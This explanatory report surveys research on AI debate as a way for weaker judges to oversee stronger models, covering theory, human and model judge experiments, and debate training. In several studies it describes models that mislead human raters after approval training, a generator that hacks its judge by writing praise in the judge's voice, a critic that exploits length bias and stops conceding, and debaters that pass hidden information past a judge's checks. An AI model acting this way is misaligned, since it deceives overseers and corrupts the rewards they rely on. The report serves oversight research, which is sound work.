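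The weakness of this design is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments, by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend too delicately on their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

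For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. To overturn it, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho$ is 4. In a mathematical proof with 1,000 steps, one bad step is enough to overturn the proof, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subquestion that might come up. If she can't, or if she knows only fragile arguments for a true claim, she will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because it makes the protocol less useful but doesn't cause it to approve false claims.

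The result holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It shows that a good enough Bob exists who needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. But the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training might not find him. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

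Those three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). If Bob can show that Alice's argument is too fragile, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random, and the debate continues there. Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support her claim, when most do not. She must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so a random pick will find one of her errors about a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, being wrong about just one would change the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects that the argument is too fragile.

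Bob needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which part of it is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. But catching a lie can take many debates. If an argument is five levels deep and $\rho$ is 4 at each level, a single debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, in which case a developer would need about 3,000 debates to be 95% sure of catching it. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion endpoints the argument would have if each claim split into 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions and receive answers.

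### When the judge gets the last step wrong

Each of these debates ends with an answer from the judge, and the guarantees depend on that answer being reliable. Suppose the judge of the receipts debate misreads handwritten 1s as 7s on one receipt in a hundred, and receipt 813 is among them. Bob makes no mistakes and leads the judge to that receipt, but the judge reads $790 instead of $190 and rules for Alice. A liar who knows about this weakness can win every time, even though the judge reads 99% of the receipts correctly.

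Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, training people to judge better, or finding out which questions people can't judge well. A majority vote won't help much, though, if most people make the same mistake.

In their safety case sketch for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues explain what a developer would need from human judges. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine writing out every possible argument and counterargument on a question and having a human judge rule at the end of every branch. Nobody could do this in practice, so debate is meant as a shortcut to the same result. If people's rulings are systematically wrong, debate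 will lead to the same wrong result.

Besides showing that the model has become good at debating, the developer has to show that good play rarely leads to wrong answers, that continued training keeps errors rare while the model is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. Showing that good play leads to correct answers requires reliable human input. Judges' random mistakes should even out over training, but mistakes from biases or emotions will not. People can't judge every debate, so the developer will also have to train a model to imitate them and show that the imitation doesn't add systematic mistakes of its own.

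Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates to measure these errors. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may do worse on other subjects. Where answers aren't known, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. The sketch covers only technical questions about AI research, not value judgements, partly because people should be less biased about technical matters. Even so, Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to achieve.

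The rules could let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Irving worked out a version of this idea in 2025. It assumes the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose any class of questions no larger than this fraction and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both sides play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive the judge being wrong about any such class.

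Under this rule, Alice couldn't defend even the correct total of the receipts, because Bob could overrule the judge on any one of them. It is also unclear which questions the fraction refers to. A judge may be right about 99% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters may keep bringing up strange ones from the other 1%. A developer can see which questions the debates end with, but can't easily measure how often people get them wrong if nobody knows the answers.

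### What the theory asks of a debater

The proofs model the judge as an oracle that answers each question the same way regardless of how confident a debater sounds or how elegantly it puts the question. They therefore exclude the effects of rhetoric by assumption and don't show that an honest debater can overcome them.

In theory, a debater needs to know the subject, break a claim into parts it can defend, and find the opponent's error or estimate where one might be, but it never needs to move an audience. Somebody also has to turn the dispute into a question the judge can answer, though, and this takes more skill with people than with evidence. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters would have to narrow their disagreement to one logical step that the judge can check without knowing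 what the words in it mean. The researchers expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and no theorem guarantees that models can explain things so clearly or that people will follow.

A debater can influence the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them as well as choosing their framing and order. They analyse a protocol in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and the judge's check catches only errors above a certain size. The debater can distort its reports by less than that without hurting its chances of winning. It can use each distorted report to pass the judge a little information about an unrelated matter, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues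 propose an extra check for small errors that persist from round to round, which would mean more work for the judge. They calculate how much information a debater could pass on this way, but not whether a person would believe it.

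## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

The proofs assume a judge whom rhetoric can't affect, so they don't predict what happens when both debaters get better at persuading an ordinary judge. The judge might learn more from the debate, or the dishonest debater might benefit more than the honest one. In 2024, Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without regard to truth and found that judges chose the right answer more often. The argument that suppressing persuasion would weaken oversight relies heavily on this result. Later experiments have reproduced it only in part, mostly where the judge depends on the debaters for evidence.

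### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They used science fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. For each question, the judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The researchers kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so there was little doubt about which answer was correct.

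The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, a set-up called an information gap. To stop the debaters from inventing plot details, the researchers gave them a quotation tool that compared each quote with the text and marked it as verified if it matched. They told the judge to trust only verified quotes.

Each debate had three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so each could attack the other's opening case in the second round and answer the attack in the third. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round. A consultant, arguing alone, could write up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument in both debate and consultancy.

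The researchers made models more persuasive mainly through best-of-N selection. The political chatbots in Hackenburg's study used a similar method, sending the highest-scoring of 12 or more drafts. In the strongest version, a model wrote 16 drafts of each argument and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, the second model hadn't read the story and wasn't told which answer was correct, so it could select only for what would sound convincing to a reader in the judge's position.

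| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | About 89% or more, from earlier work |

The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The judges had a good sense of when they might be wrong. Excluding debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence would leave 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, which would not have happened if most of the judges had been making the same mistakes.

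Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than those who just read the finished transcript. This was less expected, because Irving had come to think that judges need to ask questions during a debate.

### Two ratings for one debater

To test whether persuasiveness itself helped judges, Khan and colleagues held a tournament. They built 20 debaters from four language models, giving some more drafts to choose from and having others criticize and rewrite their drafts. Each debater played four opponents, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They used the results to calculate separate Elo ratings for each debater when arguing for correct and incorrect answers.

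Their formula also covers debates between two different models. If debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, the judge should choose the truth with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2^{I}-E_1^{C})/400}}$$

Here $E_1^{C}$ is debater 1's rating when arguing for correct answers, and $E_2^{I}$ is debater 2's rating when arguing for incorrect ones. Suppose Alice is rated 100 when arguing for correct answers and −100 when arguing for incorrect ones. If she debates a copy of herself, the one arguing for the correct answer has a 200-point advantage and should win about 76% of the time.

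Now suppose Bob is more persuasive than Alice on both sides, with a rating of 200 when he argues for the truth and −50 when he argues for a falsehood. His rating is 50 points higher than hers for a falsehood, but 100 points higher for the truth.

| Who defends the truth | Who defends the falsehood | Honest side's lead | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | 200 | 76% |
| Bob | Bob | 250 | 81% |
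| Bob | Alice | 300 | 85% |
| Alice | Bob | 150 | 70% |

The judge becomes more accurate when two Bobs replace two Alices, even though Bob is a better liar, but less accurate when Bob replaces only the liar. A developer who made its honest debaters less persuasive without weakening their opponent would create the matchup in the last row.

Like Bob, the real debaters were more persuasive with correct answers than with incorrect ones, and this truth advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions, and the judge was more accurate with the more highly rated debaters. The pattern also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk for FAR.AI, Julian Michael called this kind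 of result exactly what researchers want from scalable oversight, because truthfulness improved as the debaters got better at what they were rewarded for.

There is less evidence from human judges. The debaters in the main human experiment had a rating of 141, measured with model judges. Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates between weaker models, rated 79 and −60. People were less accurate in these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters. If the ratings measured what persuades people, the 139-point gap between these two should have affected accuracy more than the 62-point gap between the better of them and the strongest model. Humans and language models evidently find different things convincing. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the questions,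 which were different for the weaker debaters.

### The same skill in a consultant

When Khan and colleagues applied the same selection to consultants, judges became less accurate. This can happen when selection helps dishonest consultants more than honest ones. As a made-up example, suppose a judge believes honest consultants 90% of the time and dishonest ones 60% of the time. If half the consultants are honest, the judge is right 65% of the time (the average of 90% and 40%). If selecting from more drafts raises the consultants' success rates to 92% and 80%, the judge's accuracy falls to 56% (the average of 92% and 20%). If consultants always convinced the judge, accuracy would be 50%.

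The dishonest consultants did gain more from selection in the experiment. The researchers suggest that this is because companies had already trained the models to be helpful and honest. The models were good at explaining correct answers but had little practice defending wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at lying.

Dishonest debaters also had more drafts to choose from, but they faced an opponent who had read the same story. In consultancy, which has no opponent, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of the wrong verdicts. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and left out the one that would have refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable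 Experts* had found the same weakness when people played the consultant. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in that work arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that model judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but not when consultants were trained to persuade.

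So it is consistent to believe that a persuasive chatbot will mislead its users and that two persuasive debaters will inform a judge.

### Finding the quote and talking about it

A debater could be more persuasive because it found better evidence or because it wrote more seductively. Finding evidence seems to have mattered a great deal in these experiments. Among debaters built from the same model, the stronger ones used more verified quotes, and their quotes were longer. Weaker debaters made up quotes more often.

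Khan and colleagues also read all 161 verdicts that the human judges got wrong in the main test. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had failed to answer its opponent's arguments properly. In only 5%, the judge had relied on a mistaken intuition. (A verdict could have several causes.) The researchers concluded that the debaters, rather than the judges, were limiting accuracy. If so, a more skilled honest debater would have helped the judges.

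However, another of their experiments suggests that the honest side didn't need much prose. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates in which the debaters could provide only quotes, only arguments, or both. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater could then lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotes alone, and much less accurate when debaters could also comment on the quotes, so the commentary helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept the commentary in their main experiments because it is more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

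More persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers, but they were persuasive partly because they presented better evidence, and the words around the evidence made the judge less accurate. A limit on persuasion that only made a debater's style plainer might therefore do little harm, or even help, but one that made the debater worse at finding and presenting the decisive passage would weaken the evidence that helped the judge.

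Persuasiveness went with truth in a game whose designers had already removed several of the easier ways to persuade without being right. Model judges preferred longer arguments, even weak ones, and a debater's rating rose when it was allowed to write more, so the researchers set a word limit. Some model judges also changed their verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order, so the researchers had them judge every debate twice. More rounds of debate didn't always help, since GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate as a judge after the second round, and GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same for up to six.

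### What the result depends on

Khan and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The first is their reliance on the quotation tool. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who hadn't read the real one would have no way to tell. They expect useful debates in other fields to need some equivalent, such as experimental data in physics. But a model may also know things it can't cite, which no tool can easily verify.

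The experiments also tested only one kind of advantage over the judge. The debaters knew more because they had read a text, and anyone could close that gap by reading it too. A future model may instead reason better than its judge. A quote can give the judge missing information, but pointing to a line in a proof won't necessarily help a judge who can't follow the proof.

The last limit is that all the debaters were models that companies had trained with human feedback, which tends to make them honest. They often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. Rewriting the prompts and using the most plausible wrong answer available reduced this problem. Still, some of the truth advantage may exist because these models were bad at lying, rather than because falsehoods are generally harder to defend. A deceptive model might not have this weakness, and then better persuasion could help both sides equally.

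### Earlier failures with the same stories

Earlier debate experiments on QuALITY had worse results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write the arguments and other people judge them, first with one turn for each side and then with two. Kenton and colleagues, who review this work, report that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found a clear benefit with skilled human debaters and a judge who couldn't see the story. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4.

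Khan and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, better prompts and best-of-N selection, and the benefit returned. These results suggest that debate works only when the debaters are skilled enough, and that a developer who tests it with weaker ones may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. But the experiments also differed in the number of turns, the length of the arguments and how much of the story the judge could see, so skill isn't the only possible explanation.

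### When the judge can see everything

A judge who hasn't read the story has to rely on the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw. They ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets involved an article hidden from the judge. The other six, in which nothing was hidden, covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and image interpretation. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying ability judged.

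Debate beat ordinary consultancy across the board. The more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers without help. With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, although the judges did better still when they could just read the article. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
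|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The two judges in the middle are the most informative, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. Debate helped these judges a little or not at all.

The researchers also repeated the tournament with five debaters, all of which were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. But on the hidden-article questions, this advantage was only slightly larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall, and on the others it showed no clear trend. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without making judges significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the earlier finding might not generalize well beyond QuALITY. They suggested that judges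 depend more on the debaters when only the debaters can see the evidence. A judge that can read the whole problem can form its own view, so a better debater changes its verdict less often.

This was a fairly weak test of whether persuasion helps, though. The tournament used only opening statements, so honest debaters couldn't do their main job, which is to expose false claims. The debating model also rated the persuasiveness of its own drafts to choose among them, whereas Khan's team used a selector that, like the judge, hadn't seen the story. The results show only that persuasiveness added little for judges who can see everything, not that it misled them.

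The results are more encouraging when one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway, rather than one the researchers assigned, as they did in most of these experiments. On the text questions with nothing hidden, this answer was correct 84% of the time. Judges noticed wrong answers far more often in a debate than when a consultant had chosen the same wrong answer and nobody objected, though they also accepted correct answers somewhat less often. If the verdicts were used as rewards in training, a debater would be rewarded less often for its own mistakes but would sometimes lose a reward it deserved.

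### When the critic knows better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would predict when debate works for a judge who can see everything. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. A computer can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

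A generator wrote a solution, and a critic from the same model decided whether it agreed, which made the critic more like an inspector than an advocate. Both then argued their positions before a weaker judge. In the comparison protocol, a form of consultancy in which the speaker chooses its own answer, the generator defended its solution with no critic present.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracy can overstate the ability of a judge that calls every solution correct. If 60% of the solutions are correct, such a judge is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 out of 1. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, in hundredths of a point. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was correct.

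| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, could be chance | 82% | 31% |
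| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, could be chance | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three pairings where debate helped and the two where it didn't. In the first three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, it was no better or slightly worse, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening to it. The judges in the first three also checked the critic's objections, while those in the other two summarized what each side had said without checking it. The judge gpt-oss-20B usually checked solutions when only the generator argued, but mostly stopped once a critic joined in.

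All the debaters, including those in the pairings that failed, were better at checking solutions than at producing them. A developer therefore can't assume that debate will work just because finding faults is easier than solving problems. Success depends on the critic being better at finding faults than the particular judge is.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. Reducing wrongful approvals is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning. A good critic gave the judge specific evidence, such as an input on which the program would fail. Adding a second consultant did not have this effect in the programming tasks, since the judge heard more advocacy but still had no one assigned to check the solution.

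The critic did not need to be eloquent for this to work. In the three successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within about 3 points of the critic's own score, so their accuracy depended on how well the critic could judge the solution. Judges who simply copied the critic would also score this close to it, so the evidence that judges did their own checking matters. That evidence comes from a review of their written reasoning, which covered only a sample for the programming tasks.

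Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. The critic's edge and the judge's habit of checking went together in all five, so the experiment can't show which matters more or separate either from general ability. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3, because the judge did better without a critic.

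Two other studies from 2026 suggest that whether debate helps often depends on the judge's ability. Carro and colleagues found that in one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. In the same set-up, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion demands too much of weak judges. Its method has the models work together to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that the judge can check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions.

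### How much arguing is enough?

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, this made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict as with rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent critique provided essentially all of the benefit. For a developer who only needs a verdict, the ability to win a long exchange may add nothing beyond the ability to state an objection clearly once.

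That conclusion applies to debate at answer time, because Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models on the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did so in 2026 and found that the main benefit of debate emerged as training progressed.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) studied the likely effects of training without training a model. They worried that models might become more compelling faster than they become more accurate on questions that are hard to check. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers could then simulate different amounts of training by selecting the solutions that won most often, the most damaging critiques, or both. The method costs about $500 per question,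 and their main results cover only 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy, which is a small-scale version of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the effect, so solutions that won more often were also correct more often. Making the critic more persuasive, by picking the most damaging of 10 critiques, made almost no difference on average. Rebuttals improved accuracy on the programming tasks and grid puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Selecting the most persuasive rebuttals again made almost no difference.

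Taken at face value, this means that having a critic matters much more than how hard the critic tries to win. However, Arcadia Alignment describes the evidence on stronger critics as inconclusive. The ordinary critic may already have been good enough for these questions, and noise in the results would have hidden small improvements. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the same number of critiques to search for the most damaging one helped little, except in programming debates with rebuttals.

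The average also hides differences between questions. One programming problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The generator had guessed a formula that happened to fit the single worked example. One critique tested the formula on a centre with two points attached, but miscalculated and reported that the formula's answer of 6 was correct. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique tested the same network and said the answer should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

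Arcadia Alignment presents this as a critic finding a counterexample. The right answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one of the two points and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the formula, but it relied on a number that was also wrong. It had to answer in a single word, so it had no opportunity to redo the calculation. An equally specific but false counterexample to a correct solution might have persuaded it just as well.

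On five of the ten programming questions, selecting for more damaging critiques made the chosen solutions more accurate. The researchers noticed that on these questions the critic could sometimes work out an input that broke the program, so selection favoured critiques that contained one. On another question, the same selection made accuracy worse. Even the most damaging critiques there contained no working counterexample, only confident general objections and a "failing case" on which the program gave the right answer.

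## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Choosing the best of 16 drafts only finds arguments the model would already write occasionally. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so over many rounds the model can learn to convince a judge in ways it would almost never have tried before. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its simulation can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others. Testing whether that happens requires training the debaters.

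### Training for approval, with no opponent

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models for human approval, without an opponent to argue against them. One model chose between two answers to questions from QuALITY, the collection Khan and colleagues used for their debates, and argued for its choice. The other model wrote programs. The researchers then asked people whether the answers and programs were correct. Readers had the passage and three minutes for each question, and programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

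| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model of chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed, but they became better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and made up statistics that people found authoritative. The programming model learned to write tangled code that passed simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the human checker wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's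 program.

Some of this probably came from flaws in the set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task never saw the passage, so it couldn't check whether answers were correct. The model in training saw only about the first tenth of an average passage, which made at least 86% of the questions impossible to answer, so it couldn't learn to answer correctly. They switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the whole passage. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

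They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also don't dispute that training for approval can teach a model to mislead. But their result changes what one should conclude from the original experiment. A model has the most to gain from empty persuasion when it can't find the truth and its grader can't recognize it. Wen told them that the passage was left out on purpose, because Khan's human judges hadn't read the stories either. But those judges had verified quotes and, in debates, a second speaker.

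### Adding an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues hid the story from the judge and trained models both with and without an opponent. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, another small model. At each turn, it wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each speech, then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge, because the ordinary version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

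Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although training didn't reward the debaters for telling the truth. Trained consultants also convinced the judge more often, about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge was no better at telling when their answers were right.

The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from the first. The researchers also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned was specific to the original judge.

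However, most of the benefit at answer time came from hearing both sides, and the debaters didn't win by exposing each other's errors. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% with one consultant. The judge was just as accurate when neither debater could reply to the other. The opponent may have mattered more during training, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one.

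### A generator and a critic learn mathematics

The judge in that experiment depended on the debaters for evidence. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested a judge that could see the whole problem, using much larger models and more training. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the generator and the critic, with the same weights in both roles. It trained on solving problems in about half of each batch and on attacking solutions in the rest. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed, so it didn't learn from its mistakes.

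The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy. In just one run, for comparison, they also used it to reward the model for correct answers, which shows roughly what training could achieve with a perfect judge.

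| What determined the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who read the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who read the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

True answers raised the peak by 4.67 points over the judge with no critic. Debate raised it by 2.11 points, which gives

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

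This is the basis for the claim that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. The percentage makes a two-point difference sound more impressive. It is also uncertain, since the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that run's real peak were 75.85%, the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

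### After the peak

The more important difference came later in training. Without a critic, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. As a made-up example, suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.63. The generator then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge approves 69 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 75% to 94%, so anyone watching the reward would see progress, but the coefficient has fallen to 0.29. In the experiment, the coefficient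 fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

A developer training on mathematics has an answer key and could stop when accuracy peaks. Without one, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall, so a developer would reach the single speaker's 72.6% only by luck. With debate, the developer could keep training and still end near the best result. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the stable judge more important than the two extra points.

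Some of the stability may only reflect slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly will probably take longer to discover how to fool its judge. Still, the generator with a critic learned enough to reach the higher peak without learning the worst tricks.

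Without a critic, those tricks became blatant. The generator began writing approving comments in the voices of the judge and an absent opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them later. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters in order during the day and always types the one on top of the pile. A colleague learns at lunch that letter 8 is finished, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The generator answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are still waiting. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive at any point during the afternoon's typing. The generator did not check this. It added pages of praise for its own solution, including "Very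 easy to follow. Correct. Easy win", and the judge ruled in its favour.

Skill at persuading the judge also seemed to carry over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. When the researchers rewarded true answers, the model scored much higher on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when they rewarded the judge's approval. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while a mathematical method helps with only some questions. If so, a model could learn to fool the judge on every problem by training on a few where the judge is easy to fool.

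### A critic without a word limit

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. When the researchers let it write critiques of any length, they grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor whichever side wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers now think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The improvement in accuracy depended on such a restriction, so this warning deserves as much weight as the improvement. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Peak accuracy was similar with all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy remained stable.

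The limit didn't make the critic honest. It still used bold type and capitals, and it insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When it couldn't find a serious mistake, it complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The standard prompt told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but conceding lost it points regardless of the prompt. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like a critic that the researchers had told to attack.

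A short critique can be enough to refute a wrong answer when the error is easy to isolate. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the generator claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression. The critic replied that this value would require an equation to have three positive solutions, but it had only one real solution. The judge checked the algebra and correctly rejected the answer.

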